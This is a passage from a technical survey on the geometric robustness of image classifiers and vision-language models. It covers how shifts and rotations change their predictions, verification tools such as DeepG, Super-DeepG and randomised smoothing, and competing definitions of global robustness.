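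One proposed method scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the same crop wins before and after a shift, the network receives identical pixels and must give the same output. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, the probability that no one-pixel shift changes the output is provably at least 91%. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change the predicted class of 6.6% of images without the method and 1.3% with it, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

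Rotations fit a square grid less well than shifts. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) explains that layers designed for rotation are exactly equivariant in theory, but interpolation introduces errors unless the transformation maps the grid onto itself, as whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns do. *Rotation Equivariant Proximal Operator for Deep Unfolding Methods in Image Restoration* (2023) bounds the error at other angles, and this bound shrinks as the pixels get smaller and the network has more rotations built in. Invariance to one transformation does not necessarily help with others. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a change that made networks more robust to shifts did not significantly improve their robustness to rotation or scaling.

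Exact invariance can also be too strong a requirement. Rotating a 6 by 5° thirty-six times turns it into a 9, ignoring interpolation errors, so a network whose answer never changed under a 5° rotation of any input would have to give both digits the same label. Geometric robustness avoids this because it covers only a limited range of transformations of a particular image.

### How ordinary networks perform

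Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, showed that small transformations could easily make the image classifiers of the time fail. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, and tried 775 combinations on each image. An image counted as correct in the worst case only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. Their best defence was to train on the worst of ten random transformations and take a vote over several transformed copies of each image.

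| Dataset | Accuracy without transformation (%) | Under a random transformation (%) | In the worst case (%) | In the worst case, with the best defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99 | 94 | 26 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | 61 | 3 | 82 |
| ImageNet | 76 | 63 | 31 | 56 |

Losing image content at the edges of the frame was not the main cause of the low accuracy. When the CIFAR-10 images were placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, worst-case accuracy was still only 7%. Training against pixel attacks raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 3% to 6%, and lowered it on the digits from 26% to 1%.

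More recent models also change their answers when images are shifted or rotated. Rosenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, questions about 560 images. At least one sideways shift of 16 pixels or less changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the images and Gemini's for 17%. Rotations of 30° changed their answers for 15% and 16%, although some of those questions were about orientation, so a different answer could be right. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found similar rates for the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B, about 17% for both shifts and rotations. They also found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

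Performance also depends on what the image shows. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether one image was a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of rotated photographs, but only 70% of rotated handwritten characters and 53% of rotated printed letters. Recognising a rotation is different from assigning the same class to an image after it is rotated, but the results still suggest that robustness measured on photographs may not carry over to symbols.

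In *Which Way Is Up?* (November 2026), Shi and Gong tested five models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a set of photographs. This task calls for equivariance, because the estimated camera should rotate with the photograph. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered every model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for camera positions and directions. The most robust model lost 0.03, and the least robust, Depth Anything 3, lost 0.36 from a score of 0.88. Depth Anything 3's confidence was a weak sign of the problem, as it was lower for a rotated photograph than for an upright one in only 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The problem can easily arise in practice, because many cameras store upright shots sideways with a tag recording the rotation needed to correct them, and the standard software for four of the five models ignores the tag.

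Searching for failures is easier among geometric transformations than in a pixel ball, because they have only a few parameters. Trying ten random transformations per image reduced the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier to 20%. Gradient-based search, which works well for pixel attacks, only reduced it to 63% because it often got stuck. Even a fine grid of angles does not prove robustness, because a network can be correct at two neighbouring angles and fail between them. Engstrom and colleagues often found several separate intervals of angles that fooled an ImageNet classifier on the same image.

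## Verifying geometric robustness

A proof of geometric robustness, for example to rotation, has to cover every angle in a given range. Verifiers for local robustness can handle infinitely many images, but only if the images fill a simple set such as a box. The rotated versions of a photograph instead lie on a kinked curve. One solution is to enclose the curve in a simpler set and prove that the network keeps its prediction throughout it. Another is to replace the classifier with a majority vote of its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the image, which gives a statistical guarantee and works for larger images.

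### Enclosing the transformed images

An enclosure bounds each pixel by two linear functions of the transformation parameters $\kappa$. If $p(\kappa)$ is the value of one pixel in the transformed image and $B$ is the permitted range, then

$$\underline a\cdot\kappa+\underline b\;\le\;p(\kappa)\;\le\;\overline a\cdot\kappa+\overline b\qquad\text{for all }\kappa\in B.$$

The row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1 from the previous section shows what this gains over a box. When the row moves right by $s$ pixels, with $s$ between 0 and 2, the tightest box includes an impossible image in which the third pixel is white and the fourth is black. Linear bounds give

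$$0\le p_3\le 1-\tfrac{s}{2},\qquad 1-\tfrac{s}{2}\le p_4\le 1.$$

The third pixel can therefore never be brighter than the fourth, which rules out the impossible image. If we split the range at $s=1$ and bound each half separately, the bounds become exact.

The verifier treats the bounds as an extra first layer of the network, whose only input is $s$. It can then propagate linear expressions in $s$ through the other layers and check that the margin stays positive over the whole range of $s$, as in an ordinary local robustness problem. The difficult part is finding bounds that are both tight and correct.

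### DeepG: fit first, then correct

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a system called DeepG that computes such bounds for any combination of rotations, shifts, scalings, shears and changes in brightness or contrast. For each pixel, it finds a lower bound in three steps:

1. Sample some parameter values and compute the pixel at each. Use linear programming to find the linear function that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
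2. Between the samples, this function may still rise above the true pixel value. Compute an upper limit on how far.
3. Lower the function by that amount. It is now a sound bound for the entire range.

An upper bound works the same way in the other direction.

The second step relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let $f$ be the fitted function minus the true pixel value. If the slope of $f$ is at most $L$ in absolute value on an interval of width $w$, then $f$ is at most its value at the centre plus $Lw/2$ on that interval. DeepG computes this upper bound for each interval, splits the interval with the highest bound, and repeats until every bound is within a tolerance of the largest value of $f$ found so far. It obtains $L$ by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of $f$.

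In the paper's example, a handwritten digit rotates by an angle $\varphi$ between 0 and 45° (0.785 radians). At sampled angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is $1.07-0.90\varphi$. A search with a tolerance of 0.02 establishes that this line exceeds the true pixel value by at most 0.10, so lowering the line by 0.10 gives the sound bound $0.97-0.90\varphi$. As the number of samples grows, the average gap between the bound and the pixel value comes within the tolerance of the smallest possible for any linear bound.

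DeepG's tighter bounds let the verifier certify many more images. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30° either way, it certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images with DeepG's bounds and 7.1% with intervals. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 10°, the figures were 87.8% and 28.4%. A random search found failures for another 10.8% of those photographs, which left only about 1% undecided. Combined transformations were harder to certify. When digits could rotate by 5°, change size by 5% and vary in brightness and contrast, the verifier certified 34% with DeepG's bounds, although the random search found no failures.

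The results also depended on how the network was trained. For shifts of up to two pixels, Balunović and colleagues certified 12% of digits on an ordinary network, 46.5% on one trained with shifted images, and 77% on one also trained against pixel attacks. Training against pixel attacks helped because the slack in an enclosure acts like noise in the pixel values, and a network that tolerates such noise is easier to certify.

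On the largest network tested, with 558,000 neurons, computing the bounds took an average of 25 seconds per image and running the verifier took 1,652 seconds. Rotations were limited to 2° in either direction, and the network classified only 40.2% of images correctly in the first place.

### Super-DeepG

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues released Super-DeepG, which replaces DeepG's two iterative searches with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once.

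The first formula fits the line below a set of samples. The best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up. For each sample, Super-DeepG computes the range of slopes for which a line through that sample stays below the others. The best slope is always at one end of this range, so the program only compares one candidate per sample. The result is the same as with linear programming.

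The second formula gives the correction. Super-DeepG cuts the whole range into $N$ equal parts and bounds the error on all of them in a single pass, instead of repeatedly splitting the worst interval. The correction is at least as precise as DeepG's if $N\ge Lw/(2\varepsilon)$, where $w$ is now the width of the whole range and $\varepsilon$ is DeepG's tolerance. For digits rotated within a range of 1°, about 250 parts are enough. Super-DeepG can tighten the result further by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each part.

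The table compares the two tools on the same networks, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The percentages count misclassified images as failures.

| Transformation | DeepG certified (%) | Super-DeepG certified (%) | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation up to 30° | 98 | 98 | 210.7 | 0.40 |
| Digits, shift up to 1 pixel | 98 | 98 | 460.9 | 1.34 |
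| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 65 | 65 | 2,389.7 | 7.58 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 69 | 75 | 248.1 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 69 | 69 | 278.3 | 0.71 |

The first row gives the paper's headline speedup of 526 times. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG on a 20-core CPU, so the speedup reflects both better formulas and faster hardware. The two tools also pass their bounds to different verifiers, which may account for some of the extra certificates for scaling.

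Super-DeepG's speed matters mostly because it allows finer splitting. When the 60° range of rotations was split into 6° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the digits, while PWL, a slower tool that bounds each pixel with several line segments, certified 91%. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98%, every digit the network classified correctly, and still took less time than PWL. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°. The network used there classified 59% of images correctly and had no geometric training.

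### Putting the transformation inside the network

Semantify-NN, which Mohapatra and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the separate fitting step. According to Estornell and colleagues, it adds the transformation to the network as extra layers that take the transformation parameters as input. For a rotation, the input is an angle, the new layers compute the rotated image, and the original network classifies it. Rotations of up to 10° either way then form an ordinary ball of radius 10° around the angle 0, so existing local robustness tools can check the extended network.

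These tools approximate every operation separately, including the sines, cosines, absolute values and products in the rotation and interpolation formulas, so the errors accumulate. Suppose a rotated pixel takes its value from a point between two white pixels, each with value 1, using weights $1-t$ and $t$. The result is always 1, but interval arithmetic that uses only the bounds $0 \le t \le 1$ gives a range of 0 to 2. Tracking $t$ as a linear expression solves this example, but full bilinear interpolation multiplies two such weights, so it is not linear.

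Balunović and colleagues measured how much precision is lost by bounding the operations one at a time. They wrote linear bounds for each operation and compared them with intervals and with DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once:

| Transformation of digits | Intervals, certified (%) | Linear bounds per operation, certified (%) | DeepG, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift up to 0.25 pixels | 0 | 14 | 90 |
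| Scaling up to 4% | 0 | 23 | 75 |
| Shearing up to 10% | 0 | 12 | 38 |

Semantify-NN makes up for some of this loss by splitting the range into very small pieces. FGV, a fast GPU tool that also bounds each operation, does the same, but splitting has limits. On a CIFAR-10 network without special training, Cohen and colleagues found that the share of images FGV certified for rotations of up to 10° levelled off at 23%, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree. On a network trained for FGV, the two tools certified the same share in about the same time.

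### When the camera moves

Durand and colleagues extended enclosures to the homographies that a moving camera produces. They bound each pixel from below by the larger of two linear functions and from above by the smaller of two, which follows a curve more closely than a single line does. The division in the homography formula creates a new difficulty because the denominator reaches zero at a certain angle, where the function jumps and no Lipschitz constant exists. In their tests this only happened at 72° or more, far outside the ranges they verified.

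The experiments tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage certified for one network per dataset.

| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways), 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (turning up or down), 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning left or right), 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
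| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertically, 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll rotates the picture, and under the study's assumptions sideways movement shears it. Both transformations are affine, and they have the highest certification rates. Training often includes such transformations, which may partly explain their higher rates. The rates fall quickly as the range grows. For yaw, the share of certified digits dropped from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°.

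Timeouts only partly explain the zero certification rate for traffic signs. The main results report 178 timeouts for this network. If they all occurred among the 600 cases in the table's last column, the verifier could have certified at most 30% of those cases even with unlimited time. A more detailed table in the appendix shows no timeouts for this network, so the true number of timeouts is uncertain.

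In the remaining cases, any counterexample the verifier found may be an image that no camera movement would produce, because the verifier gives exact answers about the enclosure, which also contains such images. The zero therefore means that none of the 100 signs was proved robust, though the network may still be robust on some of them. Replacing the black borders with reflected image content made no difference. The study tested only one traffic-sign network, and earlier work had already found networks of this kind fragile under ordinary pixel changes.

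The same method gave weak results for a classifier that checks whether a runway is visible in images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. It certified 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1°.

### Controllers that steer from images

A controller that acts on camera images influences what it will see next, so certifying one image at a time is not enough. In July 2025, Estornell and colleagues showed how to bound everything that such a system could do over several time steps. They start from a range of possible states, for example an arm at an angle between 40° and 45°, and proceed as follows:

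1. Compute how far each object in the scene could have moved or turned, and use DeepG to bound its pixels and its outline.
2. Combine the objects into bounds on the whole image, taking into account which object covers which.
3. Propagate these bounds through the controller to get a range of possible actions.
4. Apply the equations of motion to the states and actions. This gives a range that contains every possible next state.
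5. Repeat from the new range.

They tested controllers for three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a two-link arm. Bounding a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels took between 4 and 26 seconds. The ranges remained useful for several time steps but kept growing, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. The bounds were loosest for the arm's second link.

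The proof requires a known formula that maps the system's state to the image, and a scene that divides cleanly into objects. Simulators satisfy both conditions, but a real camera also records shadows, reflections and objects that nobody modelled.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the original network is its base classifier. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to rotations, shifts and similar transformations.

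Whole-pixel shifts are the simplest case because, if reflected content fills the gap at the edge, a shift by $\alpha$ followed by a shift by $\beta$ is exactly a shift by $\alpha+\beta$. Suppose the smoothed classifier shifts each copy of an image by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the image is already shifted by $\alpha$, its copies are distributed like copies of the original whose random shifts have mean $\alpha$ instead of zero. For a small $\alpha$, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much.

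The worst case shows how much they can change. Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning class to a random copy. The votes fall fastest if the base classifier gives that class for every shift below some threshold and for none above it, and the image then moves towards the threshold. After a shift of $\alpha$, the winning class still has a probability of at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{|\alpha|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

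where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. This stays above one half, and the class keeps its majority, as long as $|\alpha|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma=10$ pixels, a class that wins 90% of the votes is safe for shifts of up to 12.8 pixels, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 23.3 pixels.

Gaussian blur also composes exactly, because the squared radii of two blurs add up. A blur cannot be negative, so the random blurs have to come from a different distribution, and Li and colleagues found that an exponential one certifies a larger range. Combining two brightness and contrast changes gives another change of the same kind, but their parameters don't simply add, because a contrast change rescales any earlier brightness change. The certificate needs an extra step to account for this.

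### Rotations and interpolation errors

Rotating an image by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation interpolates. The argument for shifts therefore does not apply. TSS instead uses a smoothed classifier that adds random noise to the pixel values, and certifies a range of rotations in four steps:

1. Choose a series of closely spaced angles and rotate the image by each.
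2. Classify many noisy copies of each rotated image. By the argument used for shifts, the result holds for every image within some distance $R$, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.
3. Compute an upper bound $M$ on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest one from step 1.
4. If $M$ is smaller than the smallest $R$, the smoothed classifier gives the same class throughout the range.

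Here each pixel ball only has to cover the rotations closest to its own angle, whereas a single ball around the original image would have to extend as far as the most extreme rotation.

Step 3 uses the same idea as DeepG. It measures distances on a finer grid of angles and adds a Lipschitz bound for the gaps. The classifier only has to be run at the coarse angles. On CIFAR-10, with 556 coarse angles and 200 finer ones between neighbours, this step took less than two seconds per image, and the result can be reused for any classifier.

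The table gives percentages of 500 test images. "Under attack" means that a search for harmful transformations did not change the correct answer.

| Transformation | TSS, certified | TSS, correct under attack | Ordinary network, correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
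| ImageNet, brightness change up to 40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report that DeepG certified 62.5% for rotations of up to 10°, not far behind TSS, but only 10.6% for rotations of up to 30°. TSS was also the first method to certify rotations on full-sized ImageNet photographs. The last two rows show that smoothing hardly improved resistance to rotation on ImageNet. Under scaling attacks, the smoothed classifier offered a proof of robustness but was correct 13 percentage points less often than an ordinary network.

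### What a smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who deploys the base network alone has no guarantee.

It is also statistical, because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network. TSS estimates a lower bound on $p$ from samples, and each estimate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate for a rotation depends on hundreds of these estimates, but the chance of a false certificate is still at most 0.1%. If the condition in step 4 is false, it fails at some particular angle, and TSS can issue a false certificate only if its estimate at that angle is wrong.

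For shifts and other transformations that compose exactly, TSS draws 100,000 random copies of each image. Even if the network assigns them all the same class, $p$ could be as low as 0.99993, so the method can never certify more than about 3.8 standard deviations. For rotations, TSS draws up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle. With 556 angles, one image could require more than five million runs of the network, although the program moves to the next angle as soon as one passes and stops as soon as one fails.

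Making a prediction without a certificate takes far fewer runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a class wins 90% of the votes on average, a majority of 22 copies is correct with 99.9% probability. At 60%, reaching the same probability takes 346 copies. A system that processes 30 frames a second would have to run its network between 660 and about 10,000 times a second. DeepG and Super-DeepG instead certify the deployed network itself, which still runs once per image.

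### Transformations without a formula

Some changes, such as the blur from a zooming lens, neither compose exactly nor have a convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the change. This surrogate has the form

$$\tau(\theta,x)=H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big),$$

where $F_1$ encodes the strength $\theta$ of the change, $F_2$ encodes the image $x$, and $H$ turns the sum into a new image. The smoothed classifier adds random noise in two places, to $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ and to the sum inside the surrogate with standard deviation $\sigma_2$. When $F_1$ is linear with matrix $A_1$, the certified range is

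$$R=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M^*},\qquad M^*=\max_{\xi}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\Big\|\frac{\partial F_2(y_\xi)}{\partial \xi}-A_1\Big\|^2}.$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and $y_\xi$ is the image after a change of strength $\xi$. The term with $\sigma_2$ measures how far the change is from composing exactly. If the change composes exactly, the term is zero and the formula reduces to the one for shifts. Otherwise, a larger $\sigma_2$ shrinks the term but makes the images harder to classify. For rotational blur on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma_1=0.5$, the certified share rose from 46.5% to 48.4% as $\sigma_2$ increased from 0.05 to 0.10, then fell to 18.3% at 0.25.

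GSmooth certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images against zoom blur, 45.3% against pixelation and 25.0% against defocus blur, none of which the earlier methods could handle. It did slightly worse than TSS on rotations of up to 10°, certifying 65.6% against TSS's 70.6%, because TSS uses a bound designed specifically for rotation. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) later introduced another smoothing method for transformations that compose exactly, including combinations of them. It bounds how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change with the transformation parameters.

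GSmooth's certificate also depends on how well the surrogate imitates the real change. Hao and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's image never differs from the really changed image by more than a small $\varepsilon$, the range for the real change is greater than $R(1-A\varepsilon)$, where $A$ depends on the surrogate but not on the classifier. This condition must hold for every strength in the range, so comparing the two images at a sample of strengths only estimates $\varepsilon$.

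### Transformations learned by a generative model

There may be no program that can add snow to a given photograph, change it to dusk, or show the road from a different driver's view. Researchers can instead train a generative model on real examples. The model takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, and produces a changed image $G(x,z)$. The images it can produce from $x$ with $z$ in a given ball form a learned perturbation set. Verification then works as in Semantify-NN, by placing the generator in front of the classifier and proving that the prediction stays the same for every $z$ in the ball.

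The proof holds only for images that the generator produces. Applying it to real snow requires assuming that the generator can produce every relevant snowy version of the photograph from some $z$ in the ball. Estornell and colleagues raise this objection to verification methods based on generative models, since a learned model may miss images that the real system will encounter. For instance, if the generator was trained only on light snow, a network could be certified as robust and still fail in a blizzard.

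One also has to assume that the generated images still show the same object. If the generator sometimes covers a stop sign completely, a failed proof may not indicate a fault in the classifier, and a successful proof would mean that the classifier reports a stop sign even when the sign is hidden.

A tolerance can weaken the first assumption. If every real changed image lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some generated one, it is enough to prove robustness on a pixel ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each generated image. We can test statistically whether $\varepsilon$ is large enough. If 6,900 real pairs of photographs that were not used to train the generator all satisfy the condition, the zero-failure bound gives 99.9% confidence that at most about 0.1% of such pairs violate it. This bound applies to pairs drawn from the same source as the test data, so it would not cover a type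 of weather absent from that source.

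## What global robustness can mean

Global robustness is a condition on every input in a domain, so a single proof also covers inputs that nobody has seen. A certificate for one image, whether against pixel changes or rotations, does not extend to other images. No useful classifier can satisfy the obvious definition of global robustness. Researchers have revised it in four ways, and a network can satisfy one version but fail another.

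### Why no classifier is locally robust everywhere

The obvious definition requires local robustness at every input in a domain $X$:

$$\forall x,x'\in X:\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=N(x')$$

Suppose that $X$ contains all possible images of a given size, and that the network assigns class A to image $a$ and class B to image $b$. The definition then fails for any $\varepsilon$ above zero:

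1. Join $a$ and $b$ by a straight line. Every point on it is also an image in $X$.
2. Cut the line into equal steps, each shorter than $\varepsilon$.
3. The first point has class A and the last has class B, so the class must change between some point and the next.
4. Those two points are less than $\varepsilon$ apart and have different classes.

With $\varepsilon=2/255$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, 128 steps of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel are enough to turn any picture of a cat into any picture of a dog. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only increases the number of steps, so only a classifier that gives every input the same class satisfies the definition.

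The same argument works in any connected domain, meaning one that isn't split into separate pieces, because a chain of short steps inside the domain joins the two points even if the straight line between them leaves it. Discrete inputs have the same problem if $\varepsilon$ is at least the gap between neighbouring values. For example, *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes its inputs as binary vectors and still restricts its definition to confident predictions.

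The argument fails when the domain consists of pieces more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Categorical features such as a person's occupation can divide a domain this way, and two earlier fairness verifiers relied on such divisions. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, object that under such a definition, changing continuous features alone could never change the class.

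### A classifier with one input

A small example helps to compare the repairs. Its input $x$ is a number between 0 and 10, class B always scores 0, and class A scores

$$f_A(x)=\max\big(-4,\;\min(4,\;10(x-3))\big).$$

The score is −4 up to $x=2.6$, climbs steeply to 4 at $x=3.4$, and stays there. The network therefore predicts B below 3 and A above 3. On the flat parts, the softmax probability of the predicted class is 98.2%.

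Suppose the correct boundary is at 5. The network is then wrong between 3 and 5, and its confidence is at its maximum for most of that range. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the obvious definition of global robustness fails because 2.9 and 3.1 are within $\varepsilon$ of each other but receive different classes.

### Limiting the change in scores

The version of global robustness that Katz and colleagues used in 2017 limits the change in scores instead. For every class $j$ and a chosen limit $\beta$,

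$$\forall x,x'\in X:\quad \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;|f_j(x)-f_j(x')|<\beta.$$

In the example, the score of A can change by 3 within a distance of 0.3, so the network passes only if $\beta$ is greater than 3.

The condition gives the predicted class some protection. If every score changes by less than $\beta$, the margin shrinks by less than $2\beta$, so an input with a margin of at least $2\beta$ keeps its class. But a network can fail the condition without any risk to its predictions, for instance if the winning score drops from 50 to 40 while all others stay near zero. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore argue that the condition misses the stable class that users of a classifier want. Scores also have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every change in score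 100 times larger.

### Allowing the network to abstain

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output $\bot$, which means that the network declines to answer. Two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other must then receive the same class, unless the network abstains on at least one of them:

$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=N(x')\ \text{ or }\ N(x)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ N(x')=\bot.$$

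A strip of abstentions wider than $\varepsilon$ must therefore separate any two classes. An ordinary network can meet this requirement by returning its prediction only where it is locally robust with radius $\varepsilon/2$. Half the distance is enough because if two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other received classes A and B, their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon/2$ of both and would have to belong to both classes.

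The example network passes if it abstains on inputs from 2.85 to 3.15. A network that always abstains also passes, so the definition is only useful together with a measure of how often the network answers correctly. The test that decides when to abstain must also be correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier implementations.

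### Requiring stability only for confident predictions

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the original classes but exempt inputs with a small margin. With $m_c(x)$ for the margin of a chosen class $c$ and a threshold $\delta>0$, they require

$$m_c(x)\ge\delta\;\Rightarrow\;N(x')=c$$

for every input $x$ and every permitted perturbation $x'$ of it. The perturbations can be a pixel ball, but also shifts, rotations or changes in brightness. A variant rules out only particular mistakes, so that a perturbed dog may become a cat but not a truck.

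They look for the smallest $\delta$ for which the property holds, just as one can look for the largest ball in which a network is locally robust. A low $\delta$ means even fairly uncertain predictions are stable. In the example, an input must be more than 0.3 from the boundary to be safe, so $\delta$ has to be just above 3.

Athavale and colleagues' 2024 definition measures confidence by the softmax probability of the predicted class, written $\mathrm{conf}(x)$:

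$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=N(x').$$

It can set a separate tolerance for each feature, and a change to the condition on the inputs turns it into a definition of fairness. Only $x$ has to be confident, so the definition is asymmetric. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a symmetric form, which applies only if both predictions are confident:

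$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(x')>\tau\;\Rightarrow\;N(x)=N(x').$$

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change to the photograph switches the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this pair of predictions violates the asymmetric form but not the symmetric one. The symmetric form suits systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. It is the same as the abstention definition if we treat every prediction at or below the threshold as an abstention.

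The asymmetric form implies the symmetric one at the same threshold or any higher one, but not the reverse. In the example, the asymmetric form holds from a margin of 3 (95.3% confidence) and the symmetric form from a margin of 1.5 (81.8%). If we raise $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, the symmetric form still holds from 92.4%, but the asymmetric form fails at every threshold below the network's maximum confidence, because the input 3.4 has that confidence and can cross the boundary.

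With two classes, the margin determines the softmax probability. With more classes it only gives a range, because the probability also depends on how many other classes score nearly as high as the runner-up. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, derive bounds that amount to the following for $k$ classes and a margin $M$:

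$$\frac{1}{1+(k-1)e^{-M}}\;\le\;\mathrm{conf}(x)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

With ten classes, a margin of 2.2 can correspond to any confidence from 50% to 90%, and a margin of 4.4 is needed to guarantee at least 90%. A proof for every input with a margin of at least 2.19 therefore covers every prediction above 90% confidence, but also many less confident ones.

### Restricting the domain to realistic inputs

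An image halfway between a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog looks like a double exposure, which a camera would rarely produce. If realistic inputs form separate groups, one for each class, the impossibility argument no longer applies.

The simplest approach is to specify the domain by hand, though this is hard for photographs. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) does this for a network that detects anomalies in time series, using constraints on the input under which the network provably returns a particular class.

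Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use generative models, which turn random noise into images. They train one generator $G_c$ for each class $c$ and require

$$\Pr_{z}\Big[\forall z':\ \|z-z'\|\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow N(G_c(z'))=c\Big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\delta$ is now the permitted share of failures. The distance applies to the noise and not to the pixels. The definition assumes that similar noise usually produces similar images.

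This definition uses the generator's label as the correct answer, so it tests whether the network is right. But the label is not always reliable. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, four of the digits were unrecognisable or looked like a different digit. They also did not verify the full property, because each network would have needed tens of thousands of local robustness checks. One classifier with 99.8% accuracy on ordinary test images was right on only 92.8% of unperturbed digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted examples.

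Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the domain with a probabilistic program. Such a program builds an example through a series of random choices. For a handwritten digit, it might choose the strokes, then their positions, then the thickness of the pen. A perturbed input $x'$ passes if it receives:

- the correct class for $x'$,
- the correct class for the original $x$, or
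- the class that the network gave to $x$.

The user chooses one of these three criteria. With $P$ for the distribution of realistic inputs, the network must then satisfy

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{x'}[x'\text{ fails}]>t\Big]\le R^*+\rho,$$

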